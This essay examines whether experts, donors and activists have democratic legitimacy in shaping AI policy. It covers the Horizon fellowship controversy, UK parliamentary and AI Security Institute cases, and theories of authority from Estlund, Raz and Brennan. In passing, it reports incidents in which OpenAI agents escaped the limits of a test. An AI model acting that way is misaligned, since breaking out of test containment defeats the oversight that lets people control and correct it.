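# The democratic legitimacy of expert and activist influence over AI policy

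## What legitimacy means and why AI policy raises the question

AI policy consists of the laws, agency rules, technical standards and voluntary promises that govern how companies build and release artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable systems at any given time. Few people understand those systems well. By one estimate, about 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety in 2025, about 600 on technical research and 500 on other work, including policy. Other engineers and academics can also follow the details, but the whole group is still tiny compared with the population subject to the rules. Members of this group advise legislators and agencies, and most of them hold no elected office.

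In September 2026, officials in the Trump administration, which opposes most AI regulation, attacked effective altruism, a movement that urges people to use reason to work out how to do the most good. Many of its adherents work on AI safety. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, called its ideology "dangerous". *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) explains that the movement is easy to caricature as elitist because its members, according to a 2024 survey, were mostly male, 75% white, highly educated and 32 years old on average. A month later, *How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) accused a network of political committees, philanthropies and research groups of a premeditated effort to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown. Wang's piece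 ran in a partisan student paper, so it is better evidence that the accusation was being made than that it is true.

The same complaint applies to the companies. *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* (Austin, 2026) quotes Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, saying that the world should accept "some bad things happening" for the sake of AI's benefits, and objects that nobody elected Altman to make that choice. When Anderson Cooper asked Dario Amodei, who runs the rival company Anthropic, on CBS in November 2025 who had elected him and Altman, Amodei replied, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Fortune, 2025). Ten months later, in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026), Amodei was calling for AI development to slow down, which would affect many people who had no say in who runs Anthropic.

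Expert and activist influence over AI policy raises two questions about legitimacy. The first is whether expert influence is legitimate when the public has given no mandate for it. The second is whether, when campaigners respond by mobilising people, as in the marches of 2026, the turnout provides a mandate or only amplifies a motivated minority.

Nobody elected the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, federal judges, or op-ed writers, yet most people think that at least some of them are entitled to do what they do. So the fact that nobody elected the experts and activists who influence AI policy doesn't settle whether either group's influence is legitimate. Anyone who objects on those grounds needs to explain when the lack of an election matters, which requires defining some terms.

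### Legitimacy

In *Legitimacy*, Bagg and Knight (2014) frame the general question as why anyone is allowed to tell anyone else what to do. Legitimacy is the moral standing of a rule or ruler to govern others. People often confuse it with being legal, being right or being accepted.

Legality is the easiest to distinguish from legitimacy. For decades parts of the United States used literacy tests to keep Black citizens from voting, and in 1959 the Supreme Court upheld such a test. The tests were legal, but it is hard to believe that legislatures chosen that way had good standing to rule the people they had shut out. Similarly, a company that trains an AI model no statute forbids is acting legally, but that doesn't settle whether the company should be the one deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010), Christian Thomasius, a contemporary of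 John Locke, had already separated legitimacy from both legality and justice.

Philosophers disagree about how far legitimacy is independent of being right. Suppose that safety advocates have correctly identified a danger and the best rule against it, but get the rule adopted by deceiving a minister. Philip Pettit's theory can readily describe this as a good rule imposed in the wrong way. For Pettit, a state is just if the social order it imposes protects citizens from domination, and legitimate if it imposes that order in an appropriate way. A state can be either without the other. For John Rawls, legitimacy is a weaker standard than justice, so an unjust institution may still be legitimate, but a just one always is. Both theories allow that a legislature can be entitled to pass a foolish AI law after a fair process.

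Results may still matter to legitimacy. Jeremy Bentham thought that a law's legitimacy depended on whether it made citizens happier. The philosopher Peter argues that legitimacy cannot consist only of respect for the citizens' will, citing the case of a democratically elected government that fails to protect its population from a grave threat such as climate change. Many safety advocates would say the same about AI. Theorists distinguish output legitimacy, which depends on results, from input legitimacy, which depends on participation and consent. On either view, showing that a policy is correct does not establish that a particular group may impose it.

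Legitimacy can also mean acceptance. The sociologist Max Weber called a regime legitimate when the people living under it had faith in it. Acceptance is worth studying, and it matters in practice because people who accept a decision tend to comply with it. But it needs its own name, perceived legitimacy, since a public can accept a ruler because of propaganda or reject a fair decision because of a rumour.

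Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, discusses perceived legitimacy and shows that good performance does not guarantee even that. Social media platforms gave people far more access to an audience, but people still came to question why a few firms should set the rules of speech. The firms lost users and faced tighter regulation. Abiri expects the same pattern with AI, where people can question its makers' right to choose a system's objectives even if the system is safe, accurate and useful.

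Openness and careful thought do not by themselves confer democratic legitimacy. Anthropic publishes a constitution, a document setting out principles for its Claude models to follow. *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026) grants that the company has taken the job seriously, but objects that transparency is not the same as democratic authorisation. If that is true of a company's constitution, it is equally true of a well-sourced report from a safety institute.

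### Authority, influence, mandate and technocracy

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* distinguishes a theoretical authority, whose judgment gives others a reason to believe something, from a practical authority, whose directives give others a reason to act. A doctor who tells a patient to stop smoking is a theoretical authority. The patient may be foolish to ignore the advice but breaks no duty to the doctor by doing so. A health ministry that bans smoking in restaurants is a practical authority, and diners have a duty to comply even if they think the ban is silly. The reason a practical authority gives is usually content-independent, meaning that it depends on who issued the directive, not on the directive's merits.

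Authority is a right to make decisions that others have a duty to follow, or at least not to obstruct. A government can claim this right and be obeyed without having it. Philosophers call this *de facto* authority.

Influence is any effect on a decision that someone else has the authority to make. A doctor has influence over a patient's decisions. A medical association that briefs the ministry has influence too, as does a tobacco company that donates to the minister's campaign. The term is deliberately broad and neutral. It covers almost everything that AI safety experts do in politics, from testifying to a committee to placing staff in government offices through a funded network, and almost everything that companies do. Saying that someone has influence without authority is therefore not an accusation, since the same is true of any citizen who writes to a legislator.

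A mandate is authorisation by the public to pursue a particular policy. A party that campaigns on a restaurant smoking ban and wins has some claim to one. A party that wins on tax cuts and then bans smoking has permission to hold office and the authority to pass the ban, but no mandate for it. Elected governments are usually in this position. Critics of experts tend to overlook that an expert without a mandate is often advising a politician who has no mandate on that question either.

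Technocracy is government in which experts decide, or in which their advice decides in practice. The handbook *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) summarises a chapter by Bertsou and colleagues that describes it as decision making led by experts. The case where advice decides in practice matters more for AI. If a health minister signs every recommendation from a medical committee unread, the committee governs, even though it is officially only advisory and no one has broken a law or changed a job title. A useful test is whether the minister understands the advice well enough to refuse it, and sometimes does. This is a worry with frontier AI because few officials could check the technical advice they receive.

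### Three families of democratic theory

Whether a particular use of influence is objectionable depends partly on what democracy is for. Theorists give different answers, and three kinds matter most for the dispute over AI.

Aggregative theories treat democracy as a fair way to combine people's differing preferences. Everyone gets a vote of equal weight, and if the count is fair, the result is legitimate whatever it is. Douglas Rae argues that if each person is as likely to favour one option as the other, and nobody knows how often they will lose, majority rule gives everyone the best chance of getting what they want over the long run. David Estlund replies to arguments from fairness that a coin flip is also fair, so fairness alone cannot explain why anyone should bother to vote. In AI policy, an aggregative theorist gives a researcher who has spent ten years on the subject one vote, the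 same as someone who has never used a chatbot. But the theory takes preferences as given, and many people's views on frontier AI are new ones that experts, companies and campaigners have helped to form.

Deliberative theorists care more about the discussion that comes before a vote. They argue that because laws bind people who disagree with them, lawmakers owe those people a justification, worked out through free public reasoning among equals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* sets out the best-known version, from Jürgen Habermas, on which a law can claim legitimacy only if all citizens could assent to it in a properly constituted process of discussion. Habermas describes two tracks of deliberation. Legislatures, agencies and courts deliberate formally, while newspapers, movements and public arguments informally supply them with problems and reasons. Researchers and activists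 need no mandate to speak on the informal track, but they owe others reasons that can be examined. Asking people to trust that the evaluations are worrying gives them little to examine. The standard objection is that free discussion among reasonable people rarely ends in agreement, on AI or on other subjects. Some deliberative theorists ask citizens at least to offer only reasons that others could accept, but Thomas Christiano points out that this also imposes on people, because those who hold back their deepest convictions then have to live in a society that falls short of them.

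Egalitarian theories hold that nobody should stand above others in power. Niko Kolodny argues that political decisions are backed by force, and control over that force usually determines who gets every other kind of power, so people with more political power are the social superiors of the rest. Christiano argues that people misjudge one another's interests, usually in their own favour, so each person needs to be able to see that the others treat them as an equal. In his view, only an equal say in common decisions makes this visible. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, argues from the same value that people have a duty to obey some laws because an egalitarian procedure produced them, regardless of whether the laws are good.

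Ronald Dworkin argued that equal political power is not even a coherent goal, because officials always have more power than citizens, and people who argue well and participate tend to have more than those who don't. An egalitarian who objects to a billionaire's private line to the president has to count some influence as power over others, but counting all of it would absurdly mean that every persuasive person violates equality. Most of the argument about AI experts is over where to draw the line.

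### The actors

*Companies* build the systems, lobby over the rules and write many of them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are setting up the Standards Authority for Frontier AI to coordinate pre-release testing and incident reporting. Amodei told an interviewer that power in the industry had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident", according to Fortune (2026).

*Elected officials* in the United States include the president, Congress, state legislators and most state attorneys general. Eight of these attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 over harm to minors. *Agencies and task forces* work under people whom elected officials appoint. The Federal Trade Commission is investigating several AI companies. At its first meeting, the president's new Super Intelligence Force commissioned a report on AI risk and assigned Emil Michael, the official who had called effective altruism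 dangerous, to set up incident reporting (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*).

*AI safety advocates* are the researchers, funders, staff and campaigners who press for rules against severe harm from advanced AI. They disagree about which rules. *US Midterms Favor Candidates Backing AI Regulation* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a split between those who want developers to stop advancing AI's capabilities and those who want the most responsible developers to stay in the lead. Some advocates work in the industry themselves. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026), an essay with Audrey Tang, reports that more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies have asked Washington to back an international slowdown.

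*Other campaigners* object to AI for different reasons. In *The AI Factions*, Gage (2026) sorts American AI politics into six camps, including left and right populists who care less about extinction than about who controls the technology or where data centers are built. By 6 November, political committees focused on AI had spent $72.3 million on the 2026 elections. Of this, $27.9 million came from the camp that opposes most regulation and $44.4 million from the safety and left-populist camps together. Anthropic gave $40 million to a non-profit on the safety side.

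The *wider public* is everyone else, including people who never use AI and people in countries with no frontier company to regulate. They can vote if their governments allow it, but they have very little time to read about AI policy.

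## When expert influence over policy needs public authorisation

A researcher who publishes a paper about AI risk and a researcher who drafts an AI bill in a senator's office both have influence without authority. Hardly anyone thinks that the author of the paper needs the public's permission. Plenty of people think that the drafter does, or that whoever pays the drafter's salary does. The ways of affecting policy run roughly from persuading to deciding:

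1. *Publishing.* An expert writes a paper or an op-ed, which officials are free to ignore.
2. *Testifying.* An expert answers questions from officials who have asked to hear the answers, usually in public.
3. *Funding research.* A donor pays for other people's work, which affects what gets studied and which experts are around for officials to consult.
4. *Paying for staff in government.* A donor covers the salary of someone who works inside an official's office and helps decide which memos and visitors the official sees.
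5. *Drafting text.* An expert writes the words of a bill or rule, and an official adopts, edits or bins them.
6. *Sitting on a body that issues binding rules.* The expert votes, and other people have to comply.

A body that issues binding rules exercises authority, so it needs public authorisation. Normally, a law creates the body and someone answerable to voters appoints its members. Experts need no authorisation to publish or testify, because requiring permission to persuade people would stifle public debate. The dispute over AI experts is about forms of influence that fall between persuading people and issuing binding rules.

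The order is only rough, because a donor who funds nearly every expert on a subject may affect policy more than a junior drafter whose boss rewrites everything. But when a donor starts paying for an official's staff, the influence comes from inside the office, where rivals can't see or answer it, and the official starts to depend on someone the donor pays.

### The argument that influence needs no mandate

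People who defend expert influence, at any step short of issuing rules, usually rely on an argument like this:

1. Elected officials keep the decision.
2. Everyone has the same right to speak and to petition the government, and experts and donors are only using it.
3. Legislatures are short of technical expertise, so officials decide better with outside help.
4. If influence leaves the decision with officials, uses only rights that everyone has and helps officials decide well, it isn't a way of ruling anybody.
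5. So it needs no mandate.

Officials almost always keep the formal power to decide, but by the time a senator votes on a bill, other people have already chosen which problems deserve a bill, which experts to call and what goes in the summary. If one person made all those choices and knows far more about AI than anyone else in the office, the senator's consent may not mean much. Ordinary staff can have the same influence, and people generally accept it. But ordinary staff answer only to the senator, while a visiting fellow may also want to please a funder, particularly if the fellow hopes to keep working in a field where that funder pays many of the salaries.

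The appeal to free speech is in tension with a claim that Thomas Christiano and Niko Kolodny both defend, that citizens should have roughly equal opportunity to influence political decisions. Equal opportunity requires more than an equal right to speak, but it doesn't require equal influence. A retired teacher who spends every evening writing to legislators about AI will have more influence than a neighbour who watches football, but the neighbour can't complain about this, having had the chance to write letters too. The neighbour can complain about a billionaire who can pay for a dozen people to work in legislators' offices. Officials would then hear far more about some people's interests and opinions than about others', which neither Christiano nor Kolodny could reconcile with treating citizens as equals.

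Ronald Dworkin worried that equality of power would condemn anyone who argues well. A partial answer is that someone who wins by argument, unlike someone who pays for access, gives others something they can check and contest. But expertise is not fully separate from money. Few people can afford to spend years learning about frontier AI, and many of those who did could do so only because a donor paid them.

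Defenders of the donors can reply that the comparison leaves out the companies. Hashim and Irwin report that Leading the Future, a political committee set up to discourage AI regulation, started with more than $100 million from the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, the investor Ron Conway and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. If safety donors stopped spending, much of their influence would go to company lobbyists rather than ordinary citizens. This is a good argument against restricting only the safety donors, but it does little for their own legitimacy, since opposing another rich faction doesn't make them representative of the public.

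The claim about scarce expertise is true, at least in the United States, where Congress stopped funding its own Office of Technology Assessment in 1995. But it shows only that officials need help, not who should supply it. British MPs can turn to the House of Commons Library, whose researchers work for all of them. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026) briefed MPs on the risks, and on how much experts disagree about them, the day before a committee questioned the leading AI companies. Scarcity also undermines the claim that officials keep control of decisions, so a defender cannot rely heavily on both claims. The less an office knows about AI, the more it needs outside help and the less able it is to reject bad advice.

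Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, argues in *Just Giving* (2018) that a large gift for a public purpose is an exercise of power, because it changes what a society does. Companies can lose customers and politicians can lose voters, but a foundation has neither to punish it for a bad decision. It can also keep its reasons largely private and last forever. Because of tax breaks, other taxpayers often bear part of the cost of its gifts. Reich concludes that citizens should scrutinise big philanthropy, not just be grateful for it.

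He thinks foundations can still be justified by what he calls discovery, meaning slow, risky experiments that companies avoid because they make no profit and politicians avoid because the results arrive after the next election. If an experiment works, the public can adopt it through ordinary politics. Paying for AI safety research in the 2010s, when very few others would, fits this description well, but paying for people who help write the legislation fits it much less well, because the donor then influences both the experiment and the public's decision about it.

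Paying for staff in government is therefore a reasonable point at which to start requiring authorisation for influence. The authorisation needn't be a mandate for a particular policy. It could consist of a legislature's rules about who may pay and what the staff may do, together with the agreement of an official who knows who is paying.

### Open Philanthropy and the Horizon fellows

The best-known dispute over this kind of influence began in October 2023, when Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*. It concerned Open Philanthropy, a grantmaker closely aligned with effective altruism and funded mostly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. In 2022 Open Philanthropy had effectively created a non-profit, the Horizon Institute for Public Service, and set aside nearly $3 million for Horizon's first group of fellows.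 A year later Horizon was paying more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks.

Horizon placed fellows in influential offices. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the Senate majority leader's three main lieutenants on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Richard Blumenthal, who had just announced plans to license advanced AI, had one who came straight from OpenAI. Other current and former fellows worked at the Departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for two of the most important congressional committees for AI. The placements were legal. The Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay fellows' salaries, and the American Association for the Advancement of Science also funds congressional fellows.

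Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has policy interests, and called the arrangement a conflict of interest. David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, asked readers to imagine the pro-Israel lobby AIPAC paying for foreign policy experts in congressional offices through an ostensibly separate foundation. Others objected to the content, including Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, who worried that talk of extinction would distract lawmakers from bias, misinformation and privacy, and that licensing would entrench the leading companies.

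In response, Remco Zwetsloot, who runs Horizon, said the programme did not pursue particular policy goals, screen applicants for their beliefs about long-term risk or direct fellows to particular congressional offices. Mike Levine, speaking for Open Philanthropy, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. Heinrich's office said the senator decided his own policy and that senior aides supervised the fellow. Young's office said its fellow did little work on AI. An aide at the Senate Commerce Committee said its fellow had worked largely on the CHIPS and Science Act, a law best known for subsidising chipmakers.

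Nobody in the article disputes the initial grant or the placements, and the financial and personal ties to AI companies are also well established. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017, Moskovitz invested in Anthropic in 2021, and an Open Philanthropy officer sat on Anthropic's board. Levine called it misguided to think that money motivated any of them. He may well be right, but a conflict of interest doesn't depend on motive. A judge who owns shares in a company should step aside from its case even if everyone trusts the judge. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from Anthropic back into philanthropy. That addresses personal gain, but he would still have more money for grants if Anthropic prospers.

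The claim that the network "took over Washington" is much weaker. Politico did not identify any clause that a fellow had written or any vote that a fellow had changed. Its evidence that fellows were helping to write AI bills was an Open Philanthropy web page that listed "drafting legislation" among their expected duties, and photographs of at least two of them at a closed Senate forum. Politico fairly reported that Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was working on the licensing plan, but that refusal isn't evidence that the fellow was.

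The argument about screening is harder to settle. In a 2022 document, Open Philanthropy said that the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, but that they need not share any particular worldview. Both can be true, since choosing people for their interest in a subject differs from choosing them for their opinions. In practice, though, most people who want to spend a year on AI catastrophe think it is a serious possibility.

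### The later attacks

Critics repeatedly targeted the network but disagreed about what was wrong with it. Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* argued from the left that the Biden administration's 2022 restrictions on chip exports "gave every indication" of direction by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown think tank that Open Philanthropy funds. It cited senior White House figures who had worked at the centre and had written in favour of such controls. That evidence is equally consistent with an administration hiring people who already agreed with it.

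The conservative Washington Examiner made a similar complaint about Horizon in *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. Senator Jim Banks had hosted a fellow and then introduced a bill to give American customers priority over foreign ones for the best chips. His office did not respond when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had played a part, so the article established only that the bill came after the placement. Its stronger evidence came from Horizon's own published profiles, which described one fellow "supporting export controls" at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and another researching them at the Commerce Department bureau that administers them.

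The paper also found that Good Ventures, another organisation that Moskovitz and Tuna run, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, about four times the original grant. Zwetsloot had said that year that Horizon now operated independently of Open Philanthropy, but had not answered when Politico asked how much of its funding still came from there. Horizon says that it has many donors, that it takes no policy positions and that host offices direct the fellows' work. According to the Washington Examiner, it had placed nine fellows with Republican offices in Congress and six with Democratic ones, and some fellows had published essays against heavy AI regulation. Horizon therefore doesn't fit the description of a party machine, or of an organisation that has outgrown its founders' money.

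In November 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, blamed American distrust of AI on a $1 billion "Doomer Industrial Complex", which he said was funded by a few effective altruist billionaires (Roytburg, 2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*). He relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who has mapped hundreds of groups worried about existential risk from AI and traced much of their money to a handful of donors. She names Open Philanthropy as by far the largest donor.

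A few people plausibly supply much of the money, which is important. But the billion dollars covers all efforts to study or reduce the risk, rather than publicity alone, and Open Philanthropy spent part of its money on technical research, some of it at AI companies. Weiss-Blatt calls the ecosystem top-down, but hundreds of groups can share a donor and a vocabulary without taking orders from anyone.

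Sacks also claims that the money produced the distrust, citing a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39% of Americans. China and the United States differ in many ways besides Dustin Moskovitz's funding, so the comparison is very weak evidence about the cause. A defender of effective altruism told Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and lost jobs, rather than the dangers the billionaires talk about. A campaign could still have made people more suspicious of AI in general, but showing that would take evidence about who saw the campaign and how their views changed. When the administration renewed its attacks in September 2026, critics told Forlini that the attacks were a distraction from the public's growing concern.

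Open Philanthropy has since renamed itself Coefficient Giving, and its ties to the industry have become more important. It funds Redwood Research, a non-profit that runs on a $36 million grant and investigated a security breach involving OpenAI's agents. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), a further $40 billion a year depends on two stock market listings. If safety groups come to rely on proceeds from AI shares, Stretton's complaint will have more force than it did in 2023, even if everyone involved is sincere, because those groups would be advising on rules that could affect the value of their own endowment.

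### Experts who answer to elected officials

Two British cases have clearer authorisation. On 18 November 2026 the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) identified ten gaps in the country's AI safety rules, including the lack of any power to halt a dangerous deployment. The committee consists of eleven MPs from three parties. It had gathered expert evidence in public, and it published its invitations and some likely questions three weeks ahead in *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee* (2026).

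At the hearing on 13 October, a former OpenAI researcher told MPs that AI firms were taking "catastrophically high" risks (Koopman, 2026, *AI firms taking 'catastrophically high' risks, ex-OpenAI researcher warns MPs*). Immediately afterwards, the committee put the researchers' evidence to the four companies (*House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks*, 2026), and then it heard from officials. The final report lists the witnesses and the written evidence.

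A witness before the committee may have influenced policy more than a fellow in a Senate office, but the attempt was public, and MPs whom voters can remove decided how to respond. The committee itself only makes recommendations, and it wrote that decisions about which risks society should accept must rest with a government accountable to Parliament. But MPs choose whom to hear, which is a weakness in the process. The agenda, *AI adoption, safety and governance* (2026), lists four researchers, four company executives and three officials, but nobody from a trade union or a civil rights group.

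The AI Security Institute, which the government founded in 2023, is the other case. Its experts test frontier models as part of the state, so ministers are responsible for it and Parliament can question them about it, whereas no senator could make Coefficient Giving account for itself in this way. In September 2026 a Commons committee wrote to Kanishka Narayan, the minister for AI, to ask about OpenAI agents that had escaped the limits of a test (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Three days later, Narayan's *Artificial intelligence update* (2026) reported to Parliament on a series of such incidents, including one at the institute.

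The institute's influence became very visible that November. In *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), warned that AI's capabilities could outgrow people's ability to control it, and stressed their uncertainty. They also wrote that current safety methods have "significant limitations" (quoted in The Straits Times, *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*, 2026). A day after the letter arrived, Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee and proposed four principles for a global agreement. His office put the letter online that afternoon (AI Security Institute, 2026). In a transcript published by the MP Byrne (2026), *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*, the prime minister says the intervention came partly from the institute and partly from talks with AI companies and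 other leaders.

Neither Politico nor the Washington Examiner found a Horizon fellow who had a comparable effect. How much influence people have is therefore a bad guide to whether that influence is legitimate. The institute has a great deal of influence, and a far better claim to it than the fellows have. That claim doesn't make the institute neutral. In 2023 Politico reported that researchers affiliated with effective altruism largely dominated Britain's work on advanced AI, and employing people in a ministry doesn't change what they believe. The institute also depends on companies for access to their models, which no law obliges them to give.

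### Tests for a particular case

*Disclosure* means that the public can find out who is advising an official and who pays for the advice. Horizon meets this standard on placements, which it lists on its website, but fell short on funding when Zwetsloot would not say how much came from its founders. Parliament sets a higher standard for its own members. The House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee (2024) printed its members' relevant interests in an appendix to its report on large language models. Congress could ask all fellows and their funders for the same disclosure, whatever their politics.

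*Revocability* depends on who can end the arrangement. A senator can dismiss a fellow, and a prime minister can replace the head of an institute. Voters can't do either directly, but they can remove the senator or the prime minister. Nobody outside a foundation can remove its donors, so the office that receives their help must be able to refuse it. The Washington Examiner complains that many fellows go on to permanent government jobs. By this test that is an improvement, because the public then pays their salaries and the funder loses its leverage over them.

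*Access for rivals* means that people who disagree with a proposal can see it and respond before officials decide. In April 2023 Jeff Alstott, a researcher at the think tank RAND, sent a detailed plan for licensing advanced AI to several people in another donor's network. He said he had shared it with about 40 congressional staffers, and asked the recipients to keep it off the public internet. RAND explained that the plan wasn't final. Unfinished drafts are often private, but this one could already influence the staffers who had it, while people who would have objected had no chance to respond.

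The test for *the final decision* is the same as for technocracy: whether the official sometimes rejects advice. The public record on the Horizon offices contains assurances that senators decide for themselves, but no example of a senator rejecting a fellow's advice. The record is clearer for Burnham, whose principles came twelve days after the Commons committee called for incident reporting, independent verification, legal liability and whistleblower protection. They took up the first two but did not mention the others.

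## Whether superior knowledge gives experts a right to decide

Burnham left out half of what the Commons committee had called for. That is a good sign only if he should be free to reject advice, which isn't obvious. Nobody votes on how to set a broken leg. Neither Burnham nor most voters are experts on frontier AI, and a bad decision about it could hurt many people. These may be reasons to let the experts decide.

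Philosophers use the term "epistocracy" for the view that people who know more should rule because they know more. The view's best-known defender is Plato. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he argued that democracy brings to power people who are expert only at winning elections.

### The expert/boss fallacy

The usual argument for epistocracy goes like this:

1. At least some political questions have better and worse answers.
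2. Some people know those answers better than others do.
3. Those who know better should have authority over those who know less.

The first premise, that political questions can have right answers, is hard to deny. Even people who say politics has no right answers accept one if they think gender discrimination is unjust. AI policy also involves many factual questions, such as whether a given test would detect a model that can help someone make a virus. The second premise, that some people know more than others about the answers, is also true, at least for one question at a time. Someone who has spent years testing models will usually know more than a typical voter about whether a test works, but may know less than a union organiser about what happens to a town when its call centre closes.

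Estlund (2009), in *Epistemic Proceduralism and Democratic Authority*, accepts the first two premises and rejects the third, which he calls the expert/boss fallacy. Someone can know what ought to happen without having the right to make it happen. A surgeon may operate because the patient agreed to it, and one who kidnapped people to remove their tumours would be a criminal even if every operation succeeded. Most citizens have never agreed to anyone's rule, so experts who want to rule them need some other justification.

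Estlund thinks experts' knowledge can't give them a right to decide, partly because other people may doubt that they have that knowledge. Suppose one religion is true, and its clergy therefore know best how everyone should live. People outside the religion wouldn't accept the clergy as rulers, and Estlund thinks their refusal counts, even though they are mistaken. He concludes that political authority needs a justification acceptable to all qualified points of view. Crazy or vicious points of view, such as those of Nazis, aren't qualified, but a point of view can be qualified even if it is false.

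AI safety researchers have many qualified critics. An economist who finds talk of extinction overblown is neither crazy nor vicious, and neither is a civil rights lawyer who thinks it distracts from biased hiring software. On Estlund's view, the researchers wouldn't be entitled to overrule these critics even if the critics were wrong. A company scientist who is certain that the risks are small wouldn't be entitled to overrule the researchers either.

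Critics of the requirement doubt that there is any principled way to sort qualified views from unqualified ones, and Estlund deliberately leaves open which views qualify. The requirement is also hard to accept in extreme cases. If a few people correctly saw that a model was about to kill everyone, it would be odd to make them wait until the sceptics agreed. A defender of Estlund could reply that it's fine to grab a stranger who is about to step in front of a bus, and that doing so doesn't give anyone authority over the stranger. That seems right, but it covers only rescues, and most AI policy consists of standing rules.

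Estlund does think knowledge matters to authority in another way, and he uses a jury as his model. A jailer who privately disagrees with a verdict has no right to open the cell, because trials, with their evidence and cross-examination, tend to reach the right answer. If the court had drawn the verdict from a hat, it's hard to see why the jailer should respect it. Estlund says something similar about democratic laws, and calls the view epistemic proceduralism. Democracy has to beat chance and be the most accurate method that all qualified points of view could accept, but it doesn't have to be more accurate than a committee of experts. If so, a company must normally obey a clumsy AI law, and an activist who thinks the law far too weak has no right to sabotage a data center. But the view faces a serious problem if voters and legislators do no better than chance on AI.

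### Raz's service conception

Joseph Raz offers experts a better argument. Raz, in *The Problem of Authority*, asks what could justify subjecting one's will to someone else's. His answer, the service conception, is that an authority earns its position by helping people do what they already have reason to do. Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, identifies three conditions in the theory:

1. People act better on the reasons they already have by following the authority than by relying on their own judgement. Raz calls this the normal justification thesis.
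2. On the matter in question, acting well is more important than deciding for oneself. Choosing a spouse would fail this condition.
3. The authority bases its directives on the reasons that already apply to the people under it.

An engineer deciding whether to release a model that might help hackers has a duty not to endanger strangers, whatever the law says. If government testers judge the danger more reliably than she does, she will fulfill that duty more reliably by following their ruling, even when it looks wrong to her. The ruling replaces her own assessment, because weighing it against her opinion each time would bring back the errors it was meant to prevent. The second condition holds because nobody's autonomy depends on releasing a hacking tool, and the third holds if the testers care about public safety rather than their budget.

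This avoids the expert/boss fallacy of inferring authority from expertise alone, because it gives a further reason why the expert has authority. It also doesn't require the engineer's consent or agreement from all qualified points of view.

Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, doubts that the argument can support a government. If the point of obeying experts is to make up for one's own bad judgement, people need to be better at picking experts than at answering the original question. Viehoff calls this the identifiability condition. Suppose a voter judges AI rules correctly 60% of the time, a real expert 80% and a plausible fraud 40%. A voter who can't tell the expert from the fraud and picks one at random will still be right 60% of the time, and so gains nothing by obeying. Raz accepts a similar condition, writing that "to exist authorities must be knowable". Kirby points out that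 this is hard to reconcile with Raz's view that governments may act on truths about the good life that some citizens reject.

People can often identify an expert easily, since even those who can't make shoes can tell whether a shoe fits. But laws tell people what to do all things considered, which means weighing safety against liberty, growth and everything else, so a ruler who governs by expertise would have to be an expert on morality. People can only check someone's moral record against their own moral views. A libertarian and a socialist who both do this carefully will choose different experts, but a government needs most people to obey the same one. Viehoff calls this requirement convergence.

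People could all agree to follow whoever has some visible mark of expertise, such as being head of a certain institute, without asking why the mark matters, as children obey their parents. Viehoff objects that ambitious people would then compete for the position without acquiring the expertise. Because the public never knew why it was obeying, it wouldn't notice when the arrangement stopped working.

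Viehoff's argument still allows experts a fairly large role. Voters may prefer knowledgeable candidates, and the people who design an agency may require qualifications for its staff. In those cases knowledge only helps to decide who should fill the office, and the office's authority comes from something else. His argument also doesn't cover some narrower kinds of authority. If citizens have a democratically imposed duty to limit the spread of a disease, and obeying the government's chief scientist is the best way to do that, then the scientist may have real authority over them. The engineer and the testers seem to be in the same position as the scientist, provided that a legislature has already decided what counts as too dangerous.

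### Brennan's case against equal power

Brennan (2011), in *The Right to a Competent Electorate*, agrees that expertise doesn't give anyone the right to rule, but asks what gives ignorant voters that right. He imagines a jury that ignores the trial, another that relies on conspiracy theories, and a third that convicts a defendant for being Muslim. None of these juries has any authority over the defendant, even if its verdict is correct. Brennan infers a competence principle: it is unjust to forcibly take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously alter their prospects, on the basis of an incompetent or morally unreasonable decision. Elections also have high stakes, and the losers can't opt out, so he concludes that citizens have a right to a competent electorate. One way to provide it would be to require voters to pass an exam, as drivers must.

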